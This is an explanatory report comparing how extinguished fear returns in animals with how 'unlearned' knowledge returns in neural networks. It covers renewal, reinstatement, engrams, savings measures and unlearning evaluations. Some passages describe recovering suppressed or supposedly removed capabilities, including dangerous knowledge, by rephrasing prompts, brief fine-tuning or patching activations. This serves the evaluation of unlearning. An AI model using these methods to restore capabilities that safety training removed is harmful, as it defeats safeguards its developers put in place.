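# Recovery of suppressed learned behavior in brains and artificial neural networks

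## How learned behavior is removed, and three meanings of "gone"

The recovery of suppressed learned behavior is the return of a response that an animal or an artificial neural network once learned and later stopped producing. Psychologists have studied it since Ivan Pavlov's early work on conditioning. Clinicians care about it because exposure therapy, a common treatment for phobias and post-traumatic stress disorder, is based on the same procedure that reduces fear in laboratory animals, and treated fears often relapse. Machine-learning researchers encountered a similar problem much later, when they tried to remove private data, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge from networks that had already learned it. In both fields, a behavior can disappear from ordinary tests and then come back with little or no new teaching. It is then unclear whether, while the behavior was absent, something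 opposed the original learning, the usual cues stopped reaching it, or it no longer existed. The answer also matters for value editing, the deliberate changing of what a learning agent has come to seek or avoid.

In a typical animal experiment, a researcher plays a tone that means nothing to a rat, then gives it a brief electric shock to the feet. After a few such pairings, the rat freezes at the tone alone, stopping every movement except breathing. The researcher then plays the tone repeatedly without the shock, and the freezing fades until the rat behaves much like one that was never shocked. As *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* describes, the fear can still return when the rat hears the tone in a different place (renewal), when time has passed (spontaneous recovery), or after a reminder such as a mild shock (reinstatement).

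In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), half from English text and half from Korean. They then trained it further to lose its Korean and keep its English. One of their methods pushed the model to rate every possible next token in Korean text as about equally likely. For comparison, they trained a second model of the same design on only the English half, as a standard for having no Korean. The model that had once known Korean relearned it faster than the English-only model learned it.

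### Conditioning, consolidation and the engram

Psychologists call the shock in the rat experiment the unconditioned stimulus, or US, an event that matters to the animal without any training. Food can also be a US. The tone is the conditioned stimulus, or CS, a neutral cue that comes to produce a response because it predicted the US. Extinction means both the repeated presentation of the CS without the US and the fall in responding that follows. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* explains that experiments on people often include a second neutral cue that never comes before the US, so that experimenters can tell fear of the CS from general jumpiness.

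New memories are fragile. According to the consolidation hypothesis, which *On the Involvement of BDNF Signaling in Memory Reconsolidation* describes, they become stable as neurons switch on genes and make new proteins, which build or remodel the connections between cells. Experiments by Donald Lewis and coworkers in the late 1960s contradicted the traditional assumption that this happens only once for each memory. They briefly exposed animals to a cue the animals had learned to fear, then gave them electroconvulsive shock, a current that causes a seizure. The fear weakened, but the shock had no such effect without the cue.

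Few people followed this up until 2000, when Karim Nader and colleagues ran an experiment that *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* describes. One day after training rats to associate a tone with a shock, they put the rats in an unfamiliar box and played the tone alone. Immediately afterwards, they infused anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein production, into the basolateral amygdala, a brain region that fear memory depends on. The next day, the drug had disrupted the fear only in rats that had heard the tone just before the infusion. One interpretation is that retrieving a memory makes it temporarily unstable, and a process called reconsolidation makes it stable again. A more neutral name for the result is post-retrieval amnesia, which leaves open whether the drug destroyed the memory or affected it in some other way.

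Playing the tone alone can therefore trigger different processes. According to *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence*, a brief exposure engages reconsolidation, while a long exposure, or one repeated many times, produces extinction.

Whatever the rat keeps between training and test must have some physical form, which the zoologist Richard Semon named the engram in 1904. *Memory engrams* (Josselyn and Tonegawa, 2020) defines an engram as the lasting physical or chemical changes that learning causes and that underlie the new memory. A cell belongs to the engram if the experience activates and changes the cell, and cues from the experience later reactivate it and bring about recall. Such cells seem to be necessary for recall. In one experiment on mice, killing them after tone–shock training disrupted the freezing, but killing a similar number of other cells did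 not.

### Weights, fine-tuning and unlearning

An artificial neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. The English and Korean model had about a hundred million weights, which is tiny by current standards. A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which the network encodes an input or a fact. The network computes its representations again each time it processes text, using weights that persist between uses.

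Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers it. A program calculates the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, moves each weight a small step downhill, and repeats this many times:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Fine-tuning continues training an already trained network on a narrower set of data. Safety fine-tuning aims to stop a model from behaving harmfully. A widely used form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the model for responses that people prefer. Lee, Foote and colleagues argue that such training discourages a model from using an unwanted capability on common inputs but leaves the capability intact.

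Unlearning has a more ambitious aim: to make a trained network behave as if it had never been trained on certain material, called the forget set, while keeping the effects of other material, called the retain set. The simplest method, gradient ascent, changes the minus sign in the rule above to a plus, so that the loss on the forget set goes up. Used alone, it tends to wreck the whole network, so engineers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set.

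*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that are both called "unlearning". One, which it proposes to call untraining, is to remove the influence of particular examples, such as one person's records. The other is to remove a whole behavior. The forget set then contains only a sample of the behavior, so the network must also lose what it learned from other instances. The standard for untraining is a network trained on everything except the forget set, which may still get many of the forgotten items right by generalizing from similar ones. The standard for removing a behavior is a network trained on no instances of it, like the English-only model.

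### Suppression, inaccessibility and erasure

In this report, a trace is what the original learning left behind, either the engram in a brain or the changes to the weights in a network. A behavior can disappear even when its trace does not.

A learned behavior is suppressed when later learning opposes it but its original trace remains. A rat whose fear of a tone is suppressed still links the tone with the shock, but it has also learned that the tone now comes without one. A behavior is inaccessible when its trace remains and no rival memory opposes it, but ordinary cues such as the tone no longer activate the trace. A behavior is erased when the trace itself is lost, leaving the system with no advantage over one that never learned the behavior.

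Doubt about which of these has happened is older than modern neuroscience. *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering* quotes an early discussion of amnesia, which allowed that an injury might either erase a memory or destroy its capacity to be revived, and concluded, "We are not in a position to decide between these two hypotheses." Writers on unlearning also tend to use two categories. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "deletion" when the representations specific to a class of images are gone from every layer of a network, and "suppression" when they persist in the middle layers but something masks them at the output. This definition of suppression includes inaccessibility. Comparisons with brains should separate the two, because a competing memory and lost access to a memory call for different remedies, and different observations reveal them.

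| State of the trace | Ordinary cue under changed conditions | Direct stimulation or probing | Relearning, next to a control that never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Behavior can return | Trace found | Faster than the control |
| Inaccessibility | Behavior stays absent | Trace found | Faster, if new training reaches the old trace |
| Erasure | Behavior stays absent | Nothing beyond what the control has | No faster than the control |

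Testing under changed conditions distinguishes suppression from inaccessibility. If a rat learned in one box to suppress its response to a tone, the suppression may be weaker in another box, so the tone can trigger the response again there. If the tone cannot reach the trace at all, changing the box should make no difference. With language models, the change may be as small as new wording. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) recovered "unlearned" answers by rephrasing the questions.

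To tell whether a memory has been erased or is only inaccessible, an experimenter has to bypass the cue and act on the memory trace directly. Josselyn and Tonegawa describe experiments in which researchers shocked mice in one box and arranged for the cells active at the time, in a part of the hippocampus called the dentate gyrus, to make a light-sensitive protein. In a different box, where the mice had never been shocked, they did not freeze until the researchers shone light on the marked cells. This effect depended on learning. When researchers silenced a downstream region during training so that the mice could not learn, later stimulation of the marked cells had no effect. The same technique has revealed silent engrams, which are memory traces that direct stimulation can activate but natural cues cannot. In artificial neural networks, researchers can read the internal activity or copy pieces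 of it from one model into another.

Retraining a subject alongside a control that never learned the behavior distinguishes suppression from erasure, even when no change of conditions brings the behavior back. The subject should learn faster than the control if the trace was suppressed, but no faster if it was erased.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give erasure a mathematical form. Take a question that nobody could guess the answer to, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y stand for the true answer, θ for the weights after training and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

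I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about the other. Put less formally, had the true answer been 1949, the weights after unlearning would not differ in any predictable way. This is a demanding standard, since it rules out every possible method of recovery and not only those that someone has tried. It is also one that nobody can check directly on a single model, which has only ever learned one answer. Tests of recovery are a substitute for it.

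### The savings index

The oldest measure of a hidden trace comes from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 published experiments in which he memorized lists of nonsense syllables and later memorized them again. Savings are the reduction in training that a subject needs to relearn something, compared with learning it the first time:

S = 1 − (training to relearn ÷ training to learn first)

If a rat needs 100 trials to learn a response and 40 to relearn it, then S = 1 − 40/100 = 0.6, meaning that relearning took 60% fewer trials. A value of 0 means that relearning took as long as the original learning, and 1 means that the subject needed no retraining.

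A savings value of 0.6 can mean different things about the trace, depending on how learning proceeds. *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2022) analyzes the case where memory strength grows at a constant rate ν. Learning for a time L builds a strength of νL, and a fraction f of it remains after a delay. Relearning for a time R restores the original strength, so νL = fνL + νR. Dividing by νL gives 1 = f + R/L. The savings index S = 1 − R/L therefore equals f, the fraction of the original strength that is left, however strong the memory was to begin with.

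Ebbinghaus's figures fit the constant-rate assumption well. His lists took him 1,270 seconds to learn from nothing, and his savings after a day were 0.337. Going through the lists 32 times took about 1,286 seconds, which should have saved him 0.337 × 1,286 ≈ 433 seconds the next day. That would have left about 837 seconds, and he needed 863. But a neural network seldom learns at a constant rate. Its loss usually falls fast at first and slowly later, so a savings value of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of anything survives, and two values are hard to compare unless the learning curves have similar shapes.

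A more basic difficulty is that general practice can also speed relearning. Ebbinghaus knew that people get better at memorizing syllables in general, so he practiced for a long time before his real experiments to get that improvement out of the way. The rat in the earlier example relearned its response in 40 trials, saving 60. Suppose a second rat has spent as long in the apparatus and learned other things there, but never this response. If it learns the response in 50 trials, most of the 60 trials the first rat saved have nothing to do with a surviving trace. Measured against this control, the savings are 1 − 40/50 = 0.2.

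Unlearning research has an equivalent measure, the Anamnesis Index, which the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes. It divides the time an unlearned model needs to return to within a small margin of its original accuracy by the time a model that never saw the data needs to get there. A value near 1 suggests effective unlearning, and a much lower value suggests that information remains. For the two rats, the index would be 40/50 = 0.8, which is 1 minus the controlled savings.

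In a recent version of the test, *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) fine-tunes a copy of the unlearned model on the forget set for five epochs (full passes through the data), measures accuracy after each epoch, and compares the resulting curve with that of a model retrained without the forget set. Using a copy leaves the original network unchanged, which is an advantage over animal experiments, where a rat that relearns its fear is no longer in the state the experimenter wanted to study.

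Animal researchers can easily get an untrained rat to use as a control. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that a control is usually unavailable for these models, because full retraining costs too much and outside auditors cannot obtain the training data. Deeb and Roger regard the lack of a reliable baseline as the main weakness of using relearning time as a measure. If a model recovers an ability after a certain number of steps, nobody can tell whether that number is small without knowing how many steps a model that never had the ability would need.

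### Why recovery counts for more than failure to recover

Suppose that a rat freezes at the tone in a new room, having received no shock since extinction. Nothing in the room could have taught it that this tone predicts a shock. If it does not freeze at other tones there, some of the original learning must have survived. This inference depends on the rat having had no new training since extinction.

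Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from a network's weights. They run an unlearning method on a set of independent facts, split the facts at random into two groups, retrain the model on one group, and question it about the other. Since no fact in the first group helps the model guess a fact in the second, correct answers about the second must come from information still in the weights. To check that the facts were independent, they ran the same retraining with made-up names and random birth years that the model had never seen. Its best score on the untaught group was 31.2%. Guessing among four options gives 25% on average, and the best of many runs will be somewhat higher by luck, so retraining on one group revealed little or nothing about the other.

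Much of the evidence for recovery in networks falls short of this standard. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) calls forgetting reversible when brief fine-tuning almost restores a model's original performance. In some of the paper's tests, the fine-tuning data are unrelated to what the model lost, so recovery suggests that the lost material was still stored. In others, the data are the forget set itself, which teaches the material again. The only evidence that the material survived is then the speed of relearning, but related knowledge or general skill can also speed up relearning.

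In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) try to restore an image classifier's ability to recognize a forgotten class without retraining it on any real images. They generate random points in the network's internal feature space, pick those that the final layer classifies with least confidence, label them as the forgotten class, and retrain only the final layer. They then score how much recognition of real images from the class returns and how well the network still recognizes the other classes. Because a high score could just mean that the network has good general features for telling images apart, they run the same procedure on a matched network that never saw the class and subtract its score. Several unlearning methods left a class easy to recover, but only some of them left it easier to recover than in the matched network.

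Direct probing needs the same check. Jang and colleagues took features specific to one class from an original network, amplified them, and inserted them into the middle layers of networks that had unlearned the class. Most of the twelve methods they examined failed this test. Retraining without the class failed too, as inserting the features raised accuracy on pictures of birds from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. They attribute this to pretraining, which seems right, since the retrained network started from a checkpoint that already contained rich features of many kinds of objects. Because it had learned much of the material earlier, it can't serve as a control that never learned. The restored values also came from the original network, so the test partly measures how well later layers can use information that the experimenter has put back.

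A failure to recover the behavior is harder to interpret. *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting* points out that an observer infers forgetting only from a failed attempt at retrieval. Such an attempt can fail because the right cue is missing as easily as because the memory is gone. Deeb and Roger say that their own test does not guarantee removal. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on some facts might leave the others hidden. Slow relearning does not prove removal either, because engineers can design a method that makes fine-tuning difficult without removing anything. The case for erasure therefore grows stronger with each well-chosen recovery attempt that does no better than it would on a control.

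### Traces that are partly gone

Erasure is probably a matter of degree in most real cases, although treating it as all or nothing makes definitions simpler. *Neural correlates of appetitive extinction learning* says that extinction "does not largely erase" the original memory, which allows for some loss. Donald Hebb, the psychologist whose theory of cell assemblies revived the search for the engram, expected that destroying some of the cells in an assembly would degrade a memory without abolishing it.

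Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, measure how thoroughly unlearning erases knowledge from a language model. They take a model that knows a set of facts and replace its internal activity, one layer at a time, with that of a model that never learned them. The drop in the log-probability of the right answer shows how much each layer contributes. They then repeat the procedure with activity from a model that has undergone unlearning. Each layer's score is the second drop divided by the first, so a layer with drops of 2 and then 1 scores 0.5. A weighted average over the layers runs from 0, for knowledge fully intact, to 1, for knowledge erased to the level of the model that never had it.

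They checked the scale on models of three sizes, trained without known shares of the facts. Models that had never seen 10% of the facts scored between 0.10 and 0.15, and those that had never seen half scored between 0.46 and 0.50. In these models, an average near 0.5 presumably reflects a mix of intact facts and facts that were never there, but an unlearning method might produce the same average by leaving every fact half-faded. The scores for individual facts can be used to distinguish the two cases.

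Suppression, inaccessibility and erasure are better understood as matters of degree than as separate categories, and more than one can apply to the same memory trace. For example, a rat might lose a third of the cells in an engram while extinction suppresses the rest. It would then show some renewal in a new room and some savings on relearning, though the savings would be smaller than if the engram were intact.

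## Extinction in animals: why the response comes back

Renewal, spontaneous recovery and reinstatement all show that some of the original learning survives extinction. Psychologists disagree about how much survives and about what suppresses the response until it returns.

### Renewal

Bouton and King published the classic renewal experiment in 1983. Nelson, Sanjuan and colleagues describe its design in *Experimental Renewal in Human Participants*. Rats learned to fear a tone in one conditioning chamber (context A). One group then underwent extinction, hearing the tone without shock, in the same chamber. Another group underwent extinction in an equally familiar chamber (context B), and the remaining rats had no extinction. Finally, all the rats heard the tone in context A. Those that had undergone extinction in context A showed very little fear, while those that had undergone it in context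 B showed a great deal.

Accounts differ on how much fear returned. According to Nelson and colleagues, rats that had extinction in context B showed as much fear on the first test trial as rats that had no extinction. Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues cite the same experiment in *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction* as evidence that renewed responding is weaker than responding without extinction, and conclude that extinction is only partly tied to its context. They could both be right if the two groups started the test with equal fear and it then faded faster in the rats that had extinction.

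Leaving the place of extinction is enough to cause renewal, even if the animal does not return to the place where it learned its fear. Renewal occurs when conditioning, extinction and testing take place in three different chambers, and also when conditioning and extinction take place in one chamber and testing in another. In both cases the rat has never received a shock in the test chamber, so fear of the chamber cannot be adding to fear of the tone.

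Bouton proposes that extinction gives the tone a second meaning. The tone now predicts both shock and no shock, and the context determines which meaning the animal retrieves, much as a sentence settles the meaning of an ambiguous word. The tone alone activates the original association, but the later one also needs the extinction context. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that this dependence on context comes from the order of learning. Even an association that produces a response can become specific to its context if it is the second thing an animal learns about a cue.

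A simpler explanation is that context B itself becomes a safety signal and cancels the fear that the tone still produces. Bouton and King tested this by also training their rats to fear a light, then presenting the light without shock in context B. If extinction of the tone in context B had made it a safety signal, the rats that underwent that extinction should have lost their fear of the light faster than the others, but they did not. A weak safety signal might have escaped detection, but Bouton and colleagues cite further experiments in which renewal occurred without any sign of one.

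Nelson and colleagues found a similar pattern in people playing a video game. Players learned to stop firing at an enemy spaceship when a colored sensor warned of an attack, which drained their power. They learned this in one fictional galaxy and then underwent extinction in another. When the sensor appeared in a third galaxy, they held their fire again. The galaxy used for extinction had not become a safety signal.

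### Spontaneous recovery

Bouton also treats the passage of time as a change of context. In an experiment published in 2006, Bouton and García-Gutiérrez gave some rats extinction trials 4 minutes apart and others trials 16 minutes apart. After a 16-minute pause, the extinguished response recovered only in the rats trained at 4-minute intervals. Recovery seems to have depended on whether the pause differed from the intervals the rats were used to. It cannot have depended only on how long the extinction memory had to fade, because the pause was the same for both groups.

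Some results do not fit the account. The response did not recover when trials 16 minutes apart were followed by a 4-minute pause, even though the interval had changed. Earlier experiments with a 72-hour delay found equal recovery after both kinds of spacing.

Experiments with reminders give better evidence that the extinction memory survives when the response returns. Bouton and colleagues describe experiments in which a brief visual cue appeared between extinction trials and again just before the test. The cue reduced spontaneous recovery, and a similar cue reduced renewal. If the extinction memory had decayed, the cue would have had little to retrieve. Changing both the place and the time of testing also produced more recovery than changing either alone.

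### Reinstatement

Robert Rescorla and a colleague, Heth, reported in 1975 that giving rats the shock on its own could undo much of the effect of extinction, and labeled this reinstatement. Rescorla and Cunningham (1977), in *The erasure of reinstated fear*, followed up the finding with rats that pressed a bar for food. Frightened rats stop pressing, so they measured fear with a suppression ratio:

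suppression ratio = A ÷ (A + B)

Here A is the rate of pressing during the tone and B is the rate just before it. A rat that ignores the tone scores 0.5, and one that stops pressing altogether scores 0.

In one of their experiments, 24 rats learned to fear a tone, underwent extinction, and then received four shocks without the tone. In the comparison group, the ratio was 0.44 at the end of extinction. It fell to 0.18 on the first tone after the shocks, which shows considerable fear, and rose to 0.34 on the second.

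Rats that had seen a neutral light only without shock barely reacted to it after the reminder shocks (a ratio of 0.43), which suggests that the fear returning in reinstatement is not just a general fear caused by the new shocks. Bouton (1984) made a closer comparison, between an extinguished CS and another CS that had reached the same low level of fear through conditioning alone. Making the chamber frightening increased fear of the extinguished CS but not of the other one. So although the two cues had seemed equally weak, the extinguished one had more fear to recover.

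It is less clear what the shocks restore. Rescorla and Cunningham argue that extinction weakens an animal's representation of the shock as well as the association between tone and shock, and that a fresh shock repairs the representation. In support, they found that presenting a feared light without shock before the test removed much of the reinstatement. The ratio on the first tone was 0.33, compared with 0.16 in rats that saw a neutral light. Bouton and colleagues attribute reinstatement to the chamber, which the rat learns is dangerous when it is shocked there. Shocks in an irrelevant chamber do not reinstate fear of the tone, and long exposure to the chamber after the shocks removes the effect. These results seem hard to explain if the shocks only repair a representation, which the rat would carry from one chamber to another.

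### Partial erasure in the Rescorla–Wagner rule

All three effects look like evidence that extinction leaves the original learning intact. But one of the oldest formal theories of conditioning shows how a response can return after part of its association has gone. In 1972 Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how much an animal learns on each trial:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the association between a cue and the US, and ΔV is its change on one trial. The salience of the cue, α, and a learning rate that depends on the US, β, scale the change. λ is the maximum strength the outcome supports, which is 1 if a shock comes and 0 if it does not. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, including the chamber. The part in parentheses is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the cues together predicted.

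Suppose a tone has reached V = 1, and a rat hears it without shock in a new chamber that starts at V = 0. If the tone and chamber are equally salient, with αβ = 0.1, the first trial changes each by 0.1 × (0 − 1) = −0.1. The tone is now at 0.9 and the chamber at −0.1, a total of 0.8, so the next trial changes each by −0.08. The steps shrink as the total approaches 0, and training ends with the tone at 0.5 and the chamber at −0.5. The rat shows no fear because the two cancel. In a neutral third chamber, only the tone contributes, so the response is 0.5.

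Half of the tone's association has gone, and no change of chamber can bring it back. The chamber's inhibition hides the other half. Erasure and suppression therefore come out of the same trials and the same equation. How the loss divides depends on salience, since the tone ends at

V(tone) = α(chamber) ÷ [α(tone) + α(chamber)]

A tone four times as salient as the chamber would end at 1/5, or 0.2, so extinction would be mostly erasure.

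Delamater and Westbrook (2014), in *Psychological and Neural Mechanisms of Experimental Extinction*, argue that this combination of partial erasure and new inhibitory learning can accommodate renewal, spontaneous recovery and reinstatement. Even apparently complete renewal need not contradict it, because freezing and suppression do not have to rise in proportion to V. If a strength of 0.5 is enough to frighten a rat thoroughly, losing the other half would not visibly change its behavior. The rule also offers another explanation of Rescorla and Cunningham's finding with the light. A feared light without a shock produces a large prediction error, which lowers the strength of every cue present, so it should reduce fear of the chamber faster than a neutral light does.

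The rule has two other problems. It requires the extinction chamber to become inhibitory, but Bouton and King looked for that inhibition and didn't find it. Taken literally, it also predicts that long enough extinction erases the association completely. When a rat sits in the chamber between tones and nothing happens, the outcome is higher than a chamber strength of −0.5 predicts, so that strength should rise toward 0. The tone then has to lose more strength on later trials, and with enough time in the chamber both should end near 0.

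### Latent causes and gradual extinction

Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, raise a more general objection. A rule that simply lowers an association predicts no increase in fear between the end of extinction and a later test with the same cues. They propose that an animal sorts its experiences by the hidden situations, or latent causes, that might have produced them. During conditioning, the rat is in a situation where tones come with shocks. When the shocks suddenly stop, it infers that a new situation has begun and stores what it learns there in a new memory, leaving the old one unchanged.

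A rat might conclude that it is in a new situation after only three tones without a shock. Suppose its old memory leads it to expect a shock after 95% of tones, it gives a new situation a prior probability of 1%, and it would consider shock and no shock equally likely there. Each tone without a shock is ten times as probable in the new situation (0.5) as in the old one (0.05), so it multiplies the odds of a new situation by ten. That probability rises to about 9% after one such tone, 50% after two and 91% after three. From then on, most of the learning goes into the new memory.

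The fear can return whenever the rat believes the old situation is back. A shock is good evidence of that, which would explain reinstatement. A long absence from the chamber may also make the rat less sure that the most recent situation still applies, which would explain spontaneous recovery.

If sudden change protects the old memory, gradual change should leave it open to change. Gershman and colleagues gave rats three tone–shock pairings and, a day later, 24 more tones. Rats on the standard schedule received no shocks with these tones. Rats on the gradual schedule received shocks with tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became less frequent. Rats on the reversed schedule received the same number of shocks, but with tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so the shocks became more frequent. No rat received a shock with the last nine tones. One experiment tested for spontaneous recovery after 30 days,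 with 15 or 16 rats in each group. The other tested for reinstatement the day after two reminder shocks, with 8 rats on the standard schedule and 12 on each of the others.

| Schedule | Freezing at end of extinction, then 30 days later | Freezing at end of extinction, then after reminder shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24%, then 28% | 13%, then 54% |
| Gradual | 30%, then 22% | 26%, then 32% |
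| Reversed | 27%, then 34% | 23%, then 56% |

The reinstatement result is more convincing, because in the other experiment the standard group recovered by only four percentage points, which left little for gradual extinction to prevent. *Corrigendum* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2021) removed one rat that had no recovery data, which left the main conclusion unchanged. It also reported that on the day after extinction, rats on the gradual and reversed schedules froze more than they had at the end of training, while rats on the standard schedule did not. Gradual extinction therefore did worse than standard extinction the next day but better a month later.

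Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, tested the idea in six experiments by making the shocks weaker instead of rarer. Their rats first learned with a shock of 0.8 milliamps. For gradual extinction, the shock fell to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 milliamps over the next three days, and then the tone came alone. Across the experiments, the 46 rats that had gradual extinction showed less spontaneous recovery than the 47 that had standard extinction. Presenting the weaker shocks in a scrambled order, or dropping straight to the weakest, did not reduce recovery as much, although each of these comparisons was statistically significant on only one of the two recovery tests. An earlier experiment with rabbits had found spontaneous recovery even after the unconditioned stimulus was gradually weakened. Gershman and colleagues had suggested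 that strength might be the wrong thing to reduce, but Kennedy and colleagues' results make that less likely.

Gradual extinction lost its benefit when Kennedy and colleagues moved rats to a different chamber between conditioning and extinction, or waited three weeks. In both cases it led to more recovery than standard extinction. This makes sense if a new place or a long gap is itself a reason to infer a new situation. However, the latent-cause model they simulated predicted that neither change would matter, so the results support the general idea of latent causes more than that specific model.

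Bouton's theory offers a possible alternative explanation for some of the protection against reinstatement. On this account, an occasional shock during extinction makes recent shocks part of the extinction context, so a later shock is less likely to bring back the fear, and relearning is slower. The theory does not explain why the reversed schedule, with just as many shocks, failed to protect.

The effect of gradual extinction on the old association is also uncertain. Gershman and colleagues think it weakens the fear memory itself. Kennedy and colleagues describe extinction and conditioning as sharing one memory, in which the newer information interferes more effectively with the older. Both accounts predict less recovery, but only the first involves the loss of a memory trace.

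### Fear cells and extinction cells

If extinction creates a separate memory, it should be possible to find separate cells for it. In *Distinct hippocampal engrams control extinction and relapse of fear memory*, Lacagnina, Brockway and colleagues (2019) tagged cells in the dentate gyrus of mice that were active either while the mice learned to fear a chamber or during extinction. Extinction reduced the reactivation of the fear cells and activated a second group of cells. The researchers then used light to switch each group on or off. Stimulating the fear cells increased fear, and silencing them reduced spontaneous recovery. Stimulating the extinction cells suppressed fear and prevented spontaneous recovery, and silencing them after extinction brought fear back.

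The same laboratory repeated the first part with other mice. In *Extinction training suppresses activity of fear memory ensembles across the hippocampus*, Zuniga, Han and colleagues (2024) compared six mice that returned to the chamber for five minutes a day over ten days with six that stayed in their home cages. When both groups revisited the chamber, fewer of the fear cells became active in the mice that had undergone extinction. The total number of active cells in the dentate gyrus was about the same in both groups, so extinction had changed which cells responded without reducing the region's overall activity. The fear cells were also less active in the upper part of CA1, another hippocampal region, but Zuniga and colleagues found no such reduction in the lower part, ventral CA1.

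This exception may matter for relapse. According to the review *Memory Trace for Fear Extinction*, renewal reactivates amygdala cells that were active when the animal first learned its fear. This happens when signals about the tone from the auditory cortex arrive together with signals about the context from the ventral hippocampus. A part of the fear ensemble that extinction does not quiet could contribute to those signals, though nobody has shown that it does.

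Hassell, Arellano Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal ensembles regulate circuit-induced relapse of extinguished fear*, extended the work to rats and to fear of a tone. After extinction, they used a drug to silence the nucleus reuniens, a small part of the thalamus that links the prefrontal cortex with the hippocampus. Fear of the tone returned, even in the extinction chamber. It did not return in rats that had received a different drug in the hippocampus before conditioning. That drug had stopped the rats from learning to fear the conditioning chamber, but they had still learned to fear the tone. The relapse thus depended on a memory of the place where the rats had received the shocks.

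Hassell and colleagues next reactivated the fear ensemble. They gave an artificial receptor to hippocampal cells that were active during conditioning, so that the drug CNO would later excite those cells. After extinction, seven rats received CNO and nine received an inactive injection. The rats given CNO froze no more than the others during the ten minutes before the tone, but they froze more when they heard it. Reactivating the ensemble therefore restored fear of the extinguished tone without frightening the rats by itself.

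Eight other rats had explored the chamber without shocks while the cells were being tagged, and CNO did not produce the same freezing in them. This control is limited because these rats had never learned to fear the tone, so they had no extinguished fear to recover. Activating an unrelated tagged ensemble in conditioned rats would have shown whether any artificial activity in the hippocampus is enough to disrupt the recall of extinction.

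Hassell and colleagues also tagged cells in rats that were recalling extinction. They silenced the nucleus reuniens in 13 of these rats and gave 15 others saline, then tested every rat once with CNO, which reactivated the tagged cells, and once without it. Silencing the nucleus brought fear back, and reactivating the extinction ensemble reduced this relapse. The extinction memory could therefore still suppress fear when the circuit that normally supports it was silenced.

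These experiments show that each ensemble can influence fear, but they don't show that the extinction cells normally suppress the fear cells. *Prefrontal-hippocampal interactions supporting the extinction of emotional memories* suggests that the prefrontal cortex may inhibit the fear cells directly, with the extinction ensemble forming as a by-product when the animal notices that its surroundings have become safe. The effect of silencing the nucleus reuniens fits this account and competition inside the hippocampus equally well. In both accounts, extinction suppresses the fear rather than erasing it.

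*Calcineurin Participation in Hebbian and Homeostatic Plasticity Associated With Extinction* mentions a different proposal, that extinction turns the original engram into a silent one, which would make extinction a case of inaccessibility. Renewal is a problem for this proposal because an ordinary tone in a different room can bring the fear back.

### PVLV: opposing cells for learning and extinction

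Computational neuroscientists have built the opposition between fear and extinction cells into models of how animals learn value. O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues (2007) introduced one called PVLV ("primary value and learned value"). Primary value is the innate worth of an outcome such as food or pain, and learned value is the value a cue acquires by predicting such an outcome. PVLV has a separate learning system for each, whereas many models use a single prediction error for both.

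When a light is regularly followed by food, the primary-value system learns to predict the food and cancels the burst of dopamine that the food would otherwise cause. The learned-value system learns about the light and produces a burst of dopamine when the light comes on. The learned-value system changes only when a primary outcome arrives or the primary-value system predicts one, which keeps its learning tied to real rewards. If the predicted food then fails to appear, dopamine dips below its normal level.

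*A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick et al., 2020) places the learned-value system in the amygdala and divides it into opposing cells. For rewards, bursts of dopamine strengthen acquisition cells, which count as evidence that the food is coming, while dips strengthen extinction cells, which count as evidence against it. The response depends on the difference between the two. For punishments, the model has a parallel set of cells in which the roles of bursts and dips are largely reversed.

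In PVLV, context mainly affects the extinction cells. Suppose acquisition cells add 1.0 to the response and extinction cells subtract 1.0 in the chamber where extinction took place. If a new chamber drives the extinction cells only a third as strongly, about 0.67 of the response returns. PVLV therefore produces renewal without a safety signal in the chamber or inference about hidden situations. The old learning survives because extinction mostly changes other cells. PVLV doesn't obviously explain why gradual extinction should last longer, and latent-cause theories do better on this point.

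### Evidence that extinction also unlearns

The return of a response shows that some of the original learning survived extinction, but the rest may have been erased. Delamater and Westbrook make this point against the common view that extinction leaves the first association intact. Partial erasure would explain incomplete renewal, but Bouton and colleagues can explain it equally well by supposing that part of the extinction memory works in every context.

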